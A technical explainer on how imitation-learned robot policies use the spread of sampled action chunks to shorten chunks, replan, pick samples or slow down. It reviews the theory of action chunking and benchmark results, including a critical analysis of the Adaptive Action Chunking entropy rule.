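# How robot policies act on their own uncertainty: shortening action chunks, replanning, choosing among samples and slowing down

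## What can a robot policy do with its own uncertainty besides stopping?

A robot policy is a function that turns sensor readings, mostly camera images and joint positions, into motor commands. Engineers now train many policies by imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, a few dozen or a few hundred times, while a computer records each observation and the command that followed. A neural network then learns to produce the command from the observation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this, in its simplest form, as ordinary regression. The network receives no reward and no description of the task's purpose, so where demonstrations are sparse, little in its training determines what it should do.

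Larger versions, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), start from a model pretrained on images and text from the web and accept instructions in words. One of the best known is $\pi_0$, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence.

Robot policies are often uncertain, and there are several ways to measure how uncertain they are. The obvious response to high uncertainty is to stop the robot or call a person. Newer methods, most from 2025 and 2026, let the robot continue but change how it moves. The robot may execute fewer actions from each plan, compute a new plan early, choose among several candidate plans, or slow down.

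### From noise to a chunk of actions

Most of these policies output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions computed from a single observation. Diffusion and flow policies generate the chunk from random noise. Chi and colleagues trained a diffusion policy by adding noise to recorded action sequences and having a network estimate that noise from the noisy actions and the matching observation. To act, the policy starts with a chunk of pure noise, removes part of the noise the network estimates, and repeats until a clean sequence remains. On a real robot, ten rounds were enough and took about a tenth of a second.

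Flow matching is a close relative with simpler arithmetic, which *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets out in a few lines. Let $A$ be a demonstrated chunk, $\epsilon$ a draw of noise and $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1. The mixture

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

moves in a straight line from noise to demonstration as $\tau$ grows, and its velocity along that line is $A - \epsilon$. The network $v$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture and the observation $o$. At run time $A$ is unknown, so the computer starts at pure noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps:

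$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o).$$

*ScaleVLA* uses four such steps, and *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten, with $\delta = 0.1$. Different draws of noise can produce different chunks from the same observation, so the scatter among repeated draws is a readily available measure of uncertainty.

The prediction horizon $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution horizon $h$ is the number that the robot carries out before the policy computes another chunk from a new observation. For $\pi_0$, $H$ is 50, so one chunk covers 2.5 seconds of motion on arms that take 20 commands a second. Black and colleagues executed 16 of those actions, or 0.8 seconds, and discarded the other 34. On their robots that take 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second, and they executed half of it.

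During those 0.8 seconds the robot runs open loop, so its commands stay the same even if the camera records a cup rolling away. Replanning, which means dropping the rest of the chunk and predicting a new one from a fresh observation, lets the robot respond to such changes. The computation took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so the hardware would have allowed much more frequent queries. Training fixes $H$, but engineers choose $h$ at deployment, as *Rho* (2026) points out for its own model. A larger $h$ keeps the motion steady and a smaller one keeps it responsive, so it makes sense to adjust $h$ while the robot is moving.

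### Why samples disagree

When a policy samples several action chunks for one observation, they can differ widely and may all be valid. In an example from Chi and colleagues, a robot has to push a T-shaped block into place, and the tip of its arm can reach the right side of the block by going around it on the left or on the right. Their policy learned both routes, took them about equally often, and kept to one route within each run. Researchers call each such valid way of doing a task a mode. Mixing modes causes trouble, because the average of the left-hand and right-hand paths runs into the block, and a robot that alternates between them jitters. The sensible response is to pick a route and stay on it. A robot that replans more often because its samples disagree has more opportunities to switch routes.

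The demonstrations can also be noisy, because people pause, overshoot, correct themselves and differ in skill. Pauses leave runs of near-zero commands in the data, and Chi and colleagues found that older policies, which predicted one action at a time, often got stuck reproducing them. They also compared demonstrations by proficient operators with demonstrations by people of mixed skill. On a two-armed task called Transport, their image-based policy averaged 93% success with the proficient set and 69% with the mixed one, although the mixed set was larger (300 demonstrations against 200). A policy that imitates such data faithfully will reproduce some of the scatter. Looking again does little to reduce this scatter, so a better response is to choose a sample from the dense middle of the policy's distribution rather than from its edge.

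The remaining source of uncertainty is an unfamiliar situation, such as a bowl in a place where no demonstrator put it or a change in lighting. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. The training data then do not determine what the robot should do, and possibly none of the twenty chunks is good. A new observation helps if the arm has only drifted and can return to a situation like those in the demonstrations. Otherwise, the robot needs more demonstrations or help from a person.

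Statisticians file the first two sources under aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind does not remove, and unfamiliarity under epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as relevant data arrive. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the split as

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \theta]\big).$$

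Here $a$ is the action, $x$ the observation, $D$ the training data and $\theta$ the network's weights, which range over all settings consistent with the data. The first term is the average spread of actions within one network, which comes from both multiple valid ways to act and noise in the demonstrations. The second term is the disagreement between networks with different weights, which grows where data are scarce. A robot normally runs one network, so it can estimate only the first term, however many action chunks it samples.

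In experiments, sampling detects unfamiliar situations better than the formula suggests. Lee and Har tested $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor of $\pi_0$, in simulated scenes that differed from its training, and scored each trial by the disagreement among five sampled chunks. A randomly chosen failed trial scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Small random changes to the network's weights, a stand-in for the second term, raised the figure to 87%. The 81% for sampling is an average of widely varying results. In one suite, the figure was 95% when the objects changed in appearance and 48%, no better than chance, when they changed position. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, offer a reason for such mixed results: scores from a single network can happen to follow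 how well the training data cover a situation, but the link is indirect.

Close agreement among samples also doesn't prove that only one good way exists. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports an experiment in which clockwise and counterclockwise pushes of a T-shaped object were equally common in every batch of training data. Each of ten trained policies could still push in one direction in nearly all of its runs, and the favored direction differed between policies. This result fits poorly with the balanced behavior that Chi and colleagues saw, and it means that samples may agree because of an accident of training.

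### Four ways of carrying on

None of the four adjustments changes the weights of the trained network, called the base policy. The arm in the earlier example receives 20 commands a second and normally executes 16 actions from each chunk.

The robot can execute less of a chunk when it is uncertain. It uses a measure of uncertainty to set $h$, the number of actions to execute, separately for each chunk. For example, it might execute 16 actions if the samples agree throughout, but only 6 if they scatter after the sixth. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea.

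The robot can also replan early. It starts executing the full 16-action chunk, but a check during the motion stops it, say at the ninth action, because the scene no longer matches what the policy predicted. Shortening a chunk and interrupting one both make the robot query the policy sooner, but the shortened length is chosen from information available at prediction time, while an interruption can use what has happened since.

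Choosing among samples can leave $h$ at 16. The policy draws several chunks and a rule selects one, for example the chunk that agrees best with the motion already under way. This suits a policy that has several good options, but it cannot help when none of the drawn chunks is good.

Finally, the robot can follow the same path more slowly. At half speed, the 16 actions take 1.6 seconds instead of 0.8, and the arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy if it hits something. Slowing down alone doesn't correct a path that leads to the wrong place.

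A policy can also use its uncertainty to raise an alarm. Lee and Har recorded the highest uncertainty score in each of 50 successful runs under familiar conditions and set the alarm threshold at the 49th smallest of these values. By a standard statistical argument, this limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, but only if conditions stay the same. In the failed runs that their method caught, the alarm came on average 56% of the way through. Keller and colleagues hand the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy, which stands in for a human helper.

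Both approaches need a person or another system better placed to take over. Silent adjustments do not, and a needless one uses only a little computation or time, whereas a needless alarm interrupts somebody's work. The drawback is that nobody learns the robot was unsure, and the policy that ran into difficulty is still the only one working on it. This matters in physical tasks. *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), notes that physical action leaves less room to reverse errors than work on a computer does.

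### The test suites and their clocks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from four collections of simulated tasks.

Robomimic, the oldest, has five tasks for one or two arms, from lifting a cube to hanging a tool on a frame, with human demonstrations for each. Chi and colleagues allowed 400 steps for the three simpler tasks and 700 for the other two.

LIBERO consists of four suites of ten household tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also called LIBERO-10). One task in the Long suite is to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. According to *WorldFailBench* (2026), the task counts as done when the stove is on and the pot is on the cooking region at the same time. *APT* (2026) stresses that LIBERO tests a policy on the tasks and objects it was trained on. Scores are high. GR00T N1.5, an openly available VLA that Liang and colleagues used as their starting point, reached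 94.1% with a fixed $h$ of 16, so adjusting $h$ could add less than six points.

LIBERO-PRO uses the same tasks but changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal, or the surroundings. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found that policies with more than 90% success on LIBERO dropped to zero or near-zero success under some of these changes, especially when objects were moved. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. Of the four collections, this one comes closest to testing unfamiliar situations. It also shows why such situations are difficult for methods that rely on scatter among samples, since a policy that replays a memorized motion may well produce samples that agree.

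Liang and colleagues sort RoboCasa's 24 kitchen tasks into ten of picking and placing, six with doors and drawers, five with knobs and taps, and three with buttons. GR00T N1.5 had a 59.7% success rate on these tasks, which leaves more room for improvement. Trials on real robots are far fewer. The same group ran 20 per task, so one trial changes a task's success rate by five percentage points.

Scoring is much the same everywhere. After each step, the simulator checks whether the goal condition holds. A trial succeeds if the condition holds at any step before a limit. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) labels a trial a failure if it reaches the limit first, as is usual. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed.

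Papers set different step limits on LIBERO, so their success rates are not strictly comparable, least of all for methods that take extra time to gain reliability. *ELMO* (2026) allows 280 steps for the Spatial and Object suites, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, which is between 14 and 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), these common limits are just above the length of the longest demonstration, with as few as 15 steps to spare on Long. On a task that takes as long as that demonstration, a robot that moves at half speed for a second and a half uses up those 15 steps. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* therefore doubles the limits to leave room for recovery. *MiniWAM* (2026) allows 700 steps on Long and 400 on the other suites.

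Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the time limit affects success on *LIBERO-X*, a harder benchmark related to LIBERO. They varied the limit from 0.8 to 1.5 times the average human completion time, and also removed it. Success fell severely at the tightest limit, rose substantially between 1.0 and 1.1, and levelled off beyond 1.3. They attribute the remaining failures to errors of perception or logic that more time would not fix. They chose 1.1 for their standard test because a generous limit would let a policy succeed by brute trial and error.

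A success rate omits much about how a trial went. An arm that drops a bowl at step 120 and an arm that hovers and replans until step 520 both score zero. Chen and colleagues found that only 3 of 64 benchmarks explicitly test whether a system checks the outcome of its own actions. These omissions matter because the central question about all four adjustments is whether they prevent failures or only postpone them. An adjustment prevents a failure if it lets the robot finish a task it would otherwise have botched, within the same time limit. If the robot makes the same mistake a few seconds later, or runs out of time before making it, the adjustment has only postponed the failure.

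## Why does it matter how many actions are executed before the next look?

Cutting a chunk short and replanning early both lower $h$, so the policy receives new images more often. This more frequent feedback often lowers the success rate of policies trained by imitation, sometimes drastically, even though control engineers generally prefer more feedback to less. Researchers do not agree on why the success rate falls.

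Two projects introduced action chunks in their present form to robot learning in 2023. In one, *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) presented ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) for a pair of low-cost arms that take 50 commands a second. Their demonstrations last 400 to 700 steps, so a policy that chooses each step separately has that many chances to err and drift away from its training data. A policy that executes 100 actions per query has between four and seven. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each chunk length, executed every chunk in full, and averaged the results over two simulated tasks. Success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400, where the robot acts almost entirely on its first image. Adding chunks to two older methods produced the same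 trend.

The other project was Diffusion Policy, which executes only part of each chunk, for example 8 actions. Chi and colleagues compared this to model predictive control, in which a controller plans many steps ahead, executes the start of the plan and then replans. But *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) points out that such controllers typically execute very few steps of each plan, often just one. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why a robot should do better with 8 or 50 steps than with one.

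### One policy at five settings

Liang and colleagues changed only execution, whereas the ACT experiment changed training as well. They ran the same trained GR00T N1.5, which predicts 16 actions, at five fixed values of $h$, with 100 trials per RoboCasa task and 50 per LIBERO task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | $h=2$ | $h=4$ | $h=8$ | $h=12$ | $h=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
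| RoboCasa, all 24 tasks | 47.0 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| Picking and placing | 29.6 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Doors and drawers | 57.0 | 71.3 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Knobs and taps | 59.4 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| Buttons | 64.7 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 93.6 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO Goal | 91.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 81.8 | 85.8 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 88.8 |

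Across RoboCasa, success rises by 14.2 points between $h=2$ and $h=8$, then falls by 1.5 points between $h=8$ and $h=16$. The rise is too large to be chance, but the fall could be, because with 2,400 independent trials per setting, chance typically moves the difference between two settings by about 1.4 points. The decline is clearer on LIBERO Long, where success drops from 93.4% to 88.8%, about two and a half times what chance would typically produce there.

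The groups differ more in the shape of the curve than in where it peaks. Doors and drawers gain 23 points from longer execution and lose nothing at $h=16$. Knobs and taps barely respond, and do slightly better at $h=2$ than at $h=16$. Individual tasks vary even more. Moving an object from the counter to the sink keeps improving as $h$ grows, from 6% at $h=2$ to 26% at $h=16$. Turning off the microwave peaks at 96% at $h=4$ and drops to 81% at $h=16$.

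Picking the best of the five settings for each RoboCasa task in hindsight would give an average of 64.8%, 3.6 points above using $h=8$ everywhere. Some of that margin is luck, since the highest of five noisy results tends to be too high, but it still roughly indicates how much a method could gain by choosing one $h$ per task. A method that changes $h$ during a trial could in principle gain more.

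### The price of a long chunk and of a short one

A long chunk makes the robot act on old information. Liu and colleagues measured the effect using a policy called VQ-BeT on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. They disturbed the arm's movements with random noise of increasing strength. Without noise, executing chunks open loop gave 64.0% success, against 48.9% for replanning at every step. Noise reduced success under both methods, but far less with replanning, which fell to 38.3% with moderate noise and 29.5% with strong noise. Open-loop success fell to 26.9% and 13.0%.

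Short chunks have several drawbacks, the best known of which is dithering between modes. Suppose an arm will reach a post in 16 steps, and by then it must be 8 cm to the left or right of the center line. Each action shifts it 1 cm sideways. At every query the policy picks left or right with equal probability, regardless of where the arm already is, and executes $h$ actions in that direction. The arm therefore follows a random walk with strides of $h$ centimeters. A random walk needs on average $n^2$ strides to get $n$ strides from its start, so the arm needs on average $(8/h)^2$ queries of $h$ steps each, or $64/h$ steps. With $h=8$ the first chunk takes the arm clear, but with $h=1$ it needs 64 steps on average and has only 16.

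| $h$ | Average steps to get 8 cm off center | Chance of getting there within 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10% |
| 2 | 32 | 36% |
| 4 | 16 | 75% |
| 8 | 8 | 100% |

If somebody slides the post into the arm's path after the first query, the arm with $h=8$ still continues in the same direction until the eighth action. The example also exaggerates the danger of short chunks. A real policy observes the arm's position, and once the arm is 3 cm to the left, the observation resembles those from demonstrations that went left. This may be why the policy that Chi and colleagues trained kept to one route within each run. Switching back and forth between sides is mainly a risk at the start, while the image still favors neither side.

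The robot may also jerk at each boundary between chunks, because it switches abruptly from a plan based on an old image to one based on a new image. Over 16 steps, a robot with $h=2$ starts eight chunks, compared with one for $h=16$. Zhao and colleagues noticed this jerky motion and smoothed it by averaging overlapping chunks.

Finally, executing a chunk gives a policy some memory. Most policies receive only the current image, which doesn't show how long the arm has been still. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a LIBERO task in which the robot opens the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The human demonstrators stop at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pull. If the recordings contain nine "wait" commands followed by one "pull", all with nearly the same image,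 a policy with $h=1$ learns to pull with a probability of one tenth at each step. It would pull within the first five steps in 41% of runs, possibly before it has a firm grip, and would still be waiting after twenty steps in 12%. A chunk that spans the whole pause can reproduce it correctly.

### Recent images against earlier history

Liu and colleagues turn this trade-off into an inequality. They compare two policies that see equally few past images, one executing $h$ actions per chunk and the other $h+d$, at the last step of the chunk. The policy with the shorter chunk has seen some recent states that the other has missed. The one with the longer chunk started its plan earlier, so its current action still depends on older states that the other no longer has. Let $\Delta_d$ be the error of the longer chunk minus the error of the shorter one, so that a positive value favors the shorter. Then

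$$\alpha_f - \epsilon_b\Big(1-\prod P_b(P_b+\delta_b)\Big) \;\le\; \Delta_d \;\le\; \epsilon_f\Big(1-\prod P_f(P_f+\delta_f)\Big) - \alpha_b.$$

The subscript $f$ marks the recent states and $b$ the older ones. Each $\alpha$ is the value of having seen those states, and each $\epsilon$ is the largest loss that a wrong guess about them can cause. $P_f$ is the probability that the world moves to the expected next state, and $P_b$ is the probability of inferring an earlier state correctly from a later one. Each $\delta$ is the policy's error in estimating the corresponding probability. The products run over the states that one policy has seen and the other has not.

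In a perfectly predictable world that the policy has learned well, $P_f=1$ and $\delta_f=0$. The right-hand side becomes $-\alpha_b$, and the longer chunk performs better whenever older history matters. If the world is noisy and older history matters little, $\epsilon_b$ is small, the left-hand side is close to $\alpha_f$, and the shorter chunk performs better. An engineer can't easily measure these quantities for a trained policy, so the inequality gives the direction of the effect but not a value for $h$.

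The results of a toy experiment closely matched the prediction. The demonstrator walked along a line of eleven positions and paused in the middle for a fixed number of steps. Liu and colleagues trained policies with $h$ between 1 and 10 and checked which one best reproduced the pause. When every forward move succeeded, $h=10$ matched the demonstrator exactly. When a fifth of the moves failed, $h=5$ was best, and when two fifths failed, $h=1$ was best.

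### Feedback that amplifies errors

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, offer a theory that doesn't depend on pauses or competing modes. In their setting, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state and the policy observes the state completely, but small errors can still grow exponentially with the length of the task. The policy has learned what to do on the demonstrator's path but not how to correct a deviation from it, so each time it is queried, its response may enlarge the deviation.

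Chunking stops this growth if the robot's dynamics shrink errors by themselves. The exact condition compares two copies of the robot that start in states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive commands $u_k$ and $u'_k$:

$$\|x_t-x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,$$

with $C\ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The first term means that a difference in starting position fades by a factor $\rho$ per step, and the second that the effect of a wrong command fades at the same rate. With $\rho=0.9$ and $C=1$, about 12% of a deviation remains after 20 steps. An arm that receives target positions fits this description fairly well, because a fast low-level controller pulls it toward the target whatever its current position.

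The executed chunk must then be long enough for the fading to outweigh the harm that the policy does at each query:

$$h > \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L,C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

Here $L$ limits how sharply the policy's command can change with the state, and "poly" is a polynomial in $L$ and $C$. In simplified terms, each query multiplies the deviation by at most some factor $K$, and the chunk that follows multiplies it by $\rho^h$, so errors die out if $K\rho^h<1$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $K=10$, the chunk must be at least 22 steps long. Raising $K$ to 100 only doubles this to 44, because the required length grows with the logarithm of $K$. When the chunk length is above the theorem's threshold, the error in the robot's own runs is guaranteed to stay within a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The guarantee also requires the policy to be stable under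 the dynamics it has implicitly learned, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Robomimic's tool-hanging task. They used demonstrations from a trained deterministic policy and gave the learner exact positions instead of images, which ruled out most other explanations. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, whereas the number of actions the network predicted made little lasting difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose dynamics do not shrink errors, the same change made performance much worse. The theory explains the steep rise at small $h$ well, but it explains less about the decline at large $h$ because it doesn't model outside disturbances, which a robot can't respond to until it finishes a chunk.

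### Older images and many predictors

Chunking normally combines committing to a plan with acting on old images. Lazzati and colleagues separated the two by building a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. Because this policy never commits to a sequence of actions, it should do badly if commitment is the reason chunks work.

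On the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, a diffusion policy succeeded in 68.9% of trials when it used the newest image at every step, 89.2% when it executed 10 actions per chunk, and 94.0% when it acted on images five steps old. One reason for the gains is that human behavior depends on history. Across the suite, an image from half a second earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current image did. But this explains only part of the gains, because chunking did not help most on the tasks with the most history-dependent demonstrations.

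Old images also limit how much errors grow, because the robot had drifted less when the camera took them. For a task of $T$ steps with smooth dynamics, Lazzati and colleagues prove that an error of size $\epsilon$ in a policy with $h=1$ can cause a loss on the order of $2^T\epsilon$ in the worst case. With chunks of $h$ actions, the bound falls to $(h+1)^{T/h}\epsilon$. For $T=100$ and $h=10$, the factors are about $10^{30}$ and $3\times10^{10}$. Neither is a realistic forecast. For arms that move almost directly to each commanded position, the factors are closer to $T^2$ and $T^2/h$. The delayed policy obeys the same bound as the chunked one, so in this analysis open-loop execution adds no protection beyond that of the old image.

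On Robomimic, delay recovered only part of the gain from chunks. On tool hanging, success was 28.0% with $h=1$, 51.6% with the best fixed delay and 75.2% with chunks, so delay recovered half of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues propose that the rest comes from what they call implicit ensembling. A network that predicts 20 actions from each image learns to predict any given action from any one of the 20 most recent images. It therefore contains 20 slightly different predictors, and executing a chunk uses many of them in turn. When the robot picked a random delay of zero to nine steps for each action, success on tool hanging rose to 71.8%. On three real tasks with 50 trials per method, random delays matched or beat chunks.

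Another control tested commitment directly. The robot used the same old image as a normal chunk would, but drew each action separately with fresh noise, so nothing tied one action to the next. It succeeded in 75.2% of tool-hanging trials, exactly as often as with ordinary chunks. This is strong evidence against commitment as the main benefit on these tasks, but it does not settle the two-route case, because Lazzati and colleagues report that their policies rarely offered more than one mode for a given image. Their result also did not hold at 50 to 60 commands a second, where delayed policies matched chunks only when the robot executed short runs of five actions together. ACT and some of the robots running $\pi_0$ operate in this range, at 50 commands a second.

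### What each theory predicts about replanning more often

Liu and colleagues argue that replanning more often helps when something happens that the policy did not predict, and hurts when the right action depends on what the robot was doing before. A method that shortens chunks whenever samples disagree will therefore help after a bump, but it will hurt when the robot can pass a post on either side and needs to stick with the side it had chosen. They also expect frequent replanning to do little harm if each new chunk is consistent with the current plan, and they base their method for choosing among samples on this idea.

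The stability theory implies a minimum chunk length. Below it, every extra query can enlarge the arm's deviation, especially if the arm has already drifted. Above it, longer chunks add little benefit, so shortening a chunk from 40 actions to 30 might do no harm, while shortening it from 10 to 2 could do severe harm. The bound assumes a constant $h$, so it doesn't show how much harm one short chunk does among many long ones.

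Lazzati and colleagues' results give no reason to avoid frequent computation itself, since their delayed policies compute at every step. The harm comes from relying only on the newest images. With $h=2$, every action is based on an image at most one step old, so the policy loses both the protection of older images and most of its implicit ensemble. This penalty should shrink as the policy improves. Consistent with that, the gap between $h=1$ and $h=10$ on LIBERO-90 fell from 39 points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on the Spatial suite, the gap was about one point (96.7% against 97.8%), possibly because its training data had the pauses removed.

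Short chunks also use up more of the time limit. On LIBERO Long, successful runs by the diffusion policy of Lazzati and colleagues took 350 steps on average with $h=1$ and 271 with $h=10$, under a limit of 400. Some of the failures at $h=1$ may therefore be runs that would have succeeded with more time.

All these experiments apply one execution rule throughout a trial. A robot that responds to its own uncertainty shortens only some chunks, and when it does so can change the result. In the example with the post, an extra query does no harm before the arm has moved sideways, but once the arm is 4 cm to the left, it has an even chance of sending the arm back toward the post.

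## How is the spread of sampled actions used to cut a chunk short?

Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), which Liang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, shortens some chunks and leaves others long. At every query, the policy samples 20 chunks from the same observation. A formula measures the spread of the 20 chunks at each future step, and the robot executes one of them up to the point where the spread jumps, then replans. *UA2C*, by Kim, Park and Kwon, applies the same idea to a simulated car in mixed traffic.

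### From twenty chunks to one value of h

An action for a single arm has seven components: three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. For the shift at future step $i$, the computer takes the 20 sampled values, calculates their $3\times3$ covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, and inserts it into the formula for the entropy of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

$$E_i^{\text{shift}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[(2\pi e)^3 \det \Sigma_i\big].$$

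This entropy is the logarithm of the volume of the cloud that the samples form, plus a constant. A cloud twice as wide in every direction has an entropy that is higher by $3\log 2$, or about 2.1. Rotation has the same formula. The gripper has only two states, so if $c$ of the 20 chunks close it at step $i$, then $p=c/20$ and

$$E_i^{\text{grip}} = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This is zero when all the chunks agree and 0.69 when they split ten to ten.

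AAC adds the three entropies to get $E_i$. This plain sum gives the gripper little influence, since even a ten-to-ten split between open and closed adds only as much entropy as making the cloud of sampled positions 26% wider. That may be a weakness, because Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* that competing modes in $\pi_{0.5}$ appear mostly near physical contact, for example when the policy must decide whether and when to close the gripper on a mug.

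The next step is a running average over the first $h$ actions, and the robot executes actions up to the largest jump in that average:

$$\bar E_h=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}E_i,\qquad h^*=\max\Big(\arg\max_h\big(\bar E_{h+1}-\bar E_h\big),\ \xi\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a lower limit. Suppose a chunk has eight actions, and the samples agree well for four steps and then scatter:

| $h$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
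|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy $E_h$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running average $\bar E_h$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
| Rise to the next average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 | – |

The largest rise comes after the fourth action, so the robot executes four actions and replans.

The lower limit $\xi$ ensures that the arm moves a minimum amount between queries. In their supplement, Liang and colleagues define it as the smallest number of actions whose total movement exceeds 3. Total movement is the net shift plus the accumulated rotation, plus 1 if the gripper opens or closes. If every action contributes 0.5, the robot must execute at least seven actions. At half that speed it must execute thirteen, or nine if the gripper opens or closes early. The limit carries the robot through pauses like the one at the drawer handle. But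 it is highest when the arm moves slowest, often just before contact, when fresh images should be most useful.

### Shape matters, level does not

On their project page, Liang and colleagues explain that high entropy leads to smaller chunks and low entropy to larger ones. The formula does something different, as a line of algebra shows:

$$\bar E_{h+1}-\bar E_h=\frac{E_{h+1}-\bar E_h}{h+1}.$$

Adding a constant to every step's entropy raises $E_{h+1}$ and $\bar E_h$ equally, so their difference stays the same. The entropies 11, 11, 11, 11, 14, 14, 14, 14 give $h=4$, just like the list in the table. Because entropy is logarithmic, if the sampled shifts and rotations scatter ten times as widely at every step, each $E_i$ rises by $6\log 10$, or about 13.8, and the robot still executes four actions. A policy that is very uncertain from the first step can therefore get the same $h$ as one that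 is confident throughout.

The rule can even do the opposite of what its description says. With entropies of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the next action is the most uncertain, but the average falls fastest at the start and the rule gives $h=7$, the longest it can choose for this chunk.

Dividing by $h+1$ also gives early rises more weight. In the list 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, the entropy rises by 1 after the first action and by 3 after the seventh. The early rise lifts the average by 0.50 and the late one by only 0.39, so the rule gives $h=1$. If the width of the cloud of samples grows in proportion to the step number, the largest jump in the average always comes after the first action, so the rule again gives $h=1$. The lower limit then sets $h$, which depends on how fast the arm moves rather than on uncertainty.

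Sampling noise adds to the problem. Even if the samples follow a Gaussian distribution, estimating a step's entropy from 20 of them gives a typical error of about 0.4. The errors at neighboring steps partly cancel because they come from the same 20 chunks, but the remaining error matters most at the start of the chunk. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the rule a heuristic, which seems fair.

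In practice the rule often produces sensible values. Liang and colleagues plotted the chosen $h$ for a LIBERO task in which the arm moves a bowl onto a plate. On average $h$ was large during the first 20 steps, while the arm was far from the bowl, small between about steps 30 and 50, as the gripper approached the bowl, and large again once the arm was carrying it. The samples probably agree until they reach the bowl, so entropy jumps late in the chunk when the arm is far away and within a few steps when it is close. The rule is useful for finding the next difficult moment in an otherwise sound plan, but it doesn't detect that the whole plan is doubtful.

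### What AAC achieved

Liang and colleagues compared AAC with the same five fixed settings of GR00T N1.5 used earlier to show how success depends on $h$. The table gives success rates in percent. The intervals treat all trials as independent.

| Test | Trials per method | Default, $h=16$ | Best fixed $h$ | AAC | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 2,400 | 59.7 | 61.2 ($h=8$) | 62.0 | +0.8 over $h=8$ (−1.9 to +3.6) |
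| LIBERO | 2,000 | 94.1 | 94.7 ($h=8$) | 95.0 | +0.35 over $h=8$ (−1.0 to +1.7) |
| Three tasks on a real arm | 60 | 67 | not tested | 82 | +15 over $h=16$ (−1 to +30) |

On RoboCasa, AAC succeeded in 1,488 trials, compared with 1,468 for a fixed $h$ of 8. On LIBERO, AAC led by seven trials out of 2,000. Chance could easily produce either difference. AAC's lead over the default $h$ of 16 was larger, at 2.3 percentage points on RoboCasa and 0.9 on LIBERO, but the confidence intervals for those differences also include zero.

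The gains that Liang and colleagues emphasize come mostly from tasks where the default $h$ was too long. On LIBERO Long, AAC raised success by 4 points to 92.8%, which they attribute to replanning at the right moments in long tasks, but a fixed $h$ of 8 did slightly better. The same happened on RoboCasa's knobs and taps, where AAC reached 61.4%. On LIBERO Goal, AAC scored 2.6 points below the longest setting, which was the best. AAC does remove the need to search for a good $h$ first. But on RoboCasa, its gain over $h=8$ was less than a quarter of what choosing the best fixed value for each task in hindsight would have brought.

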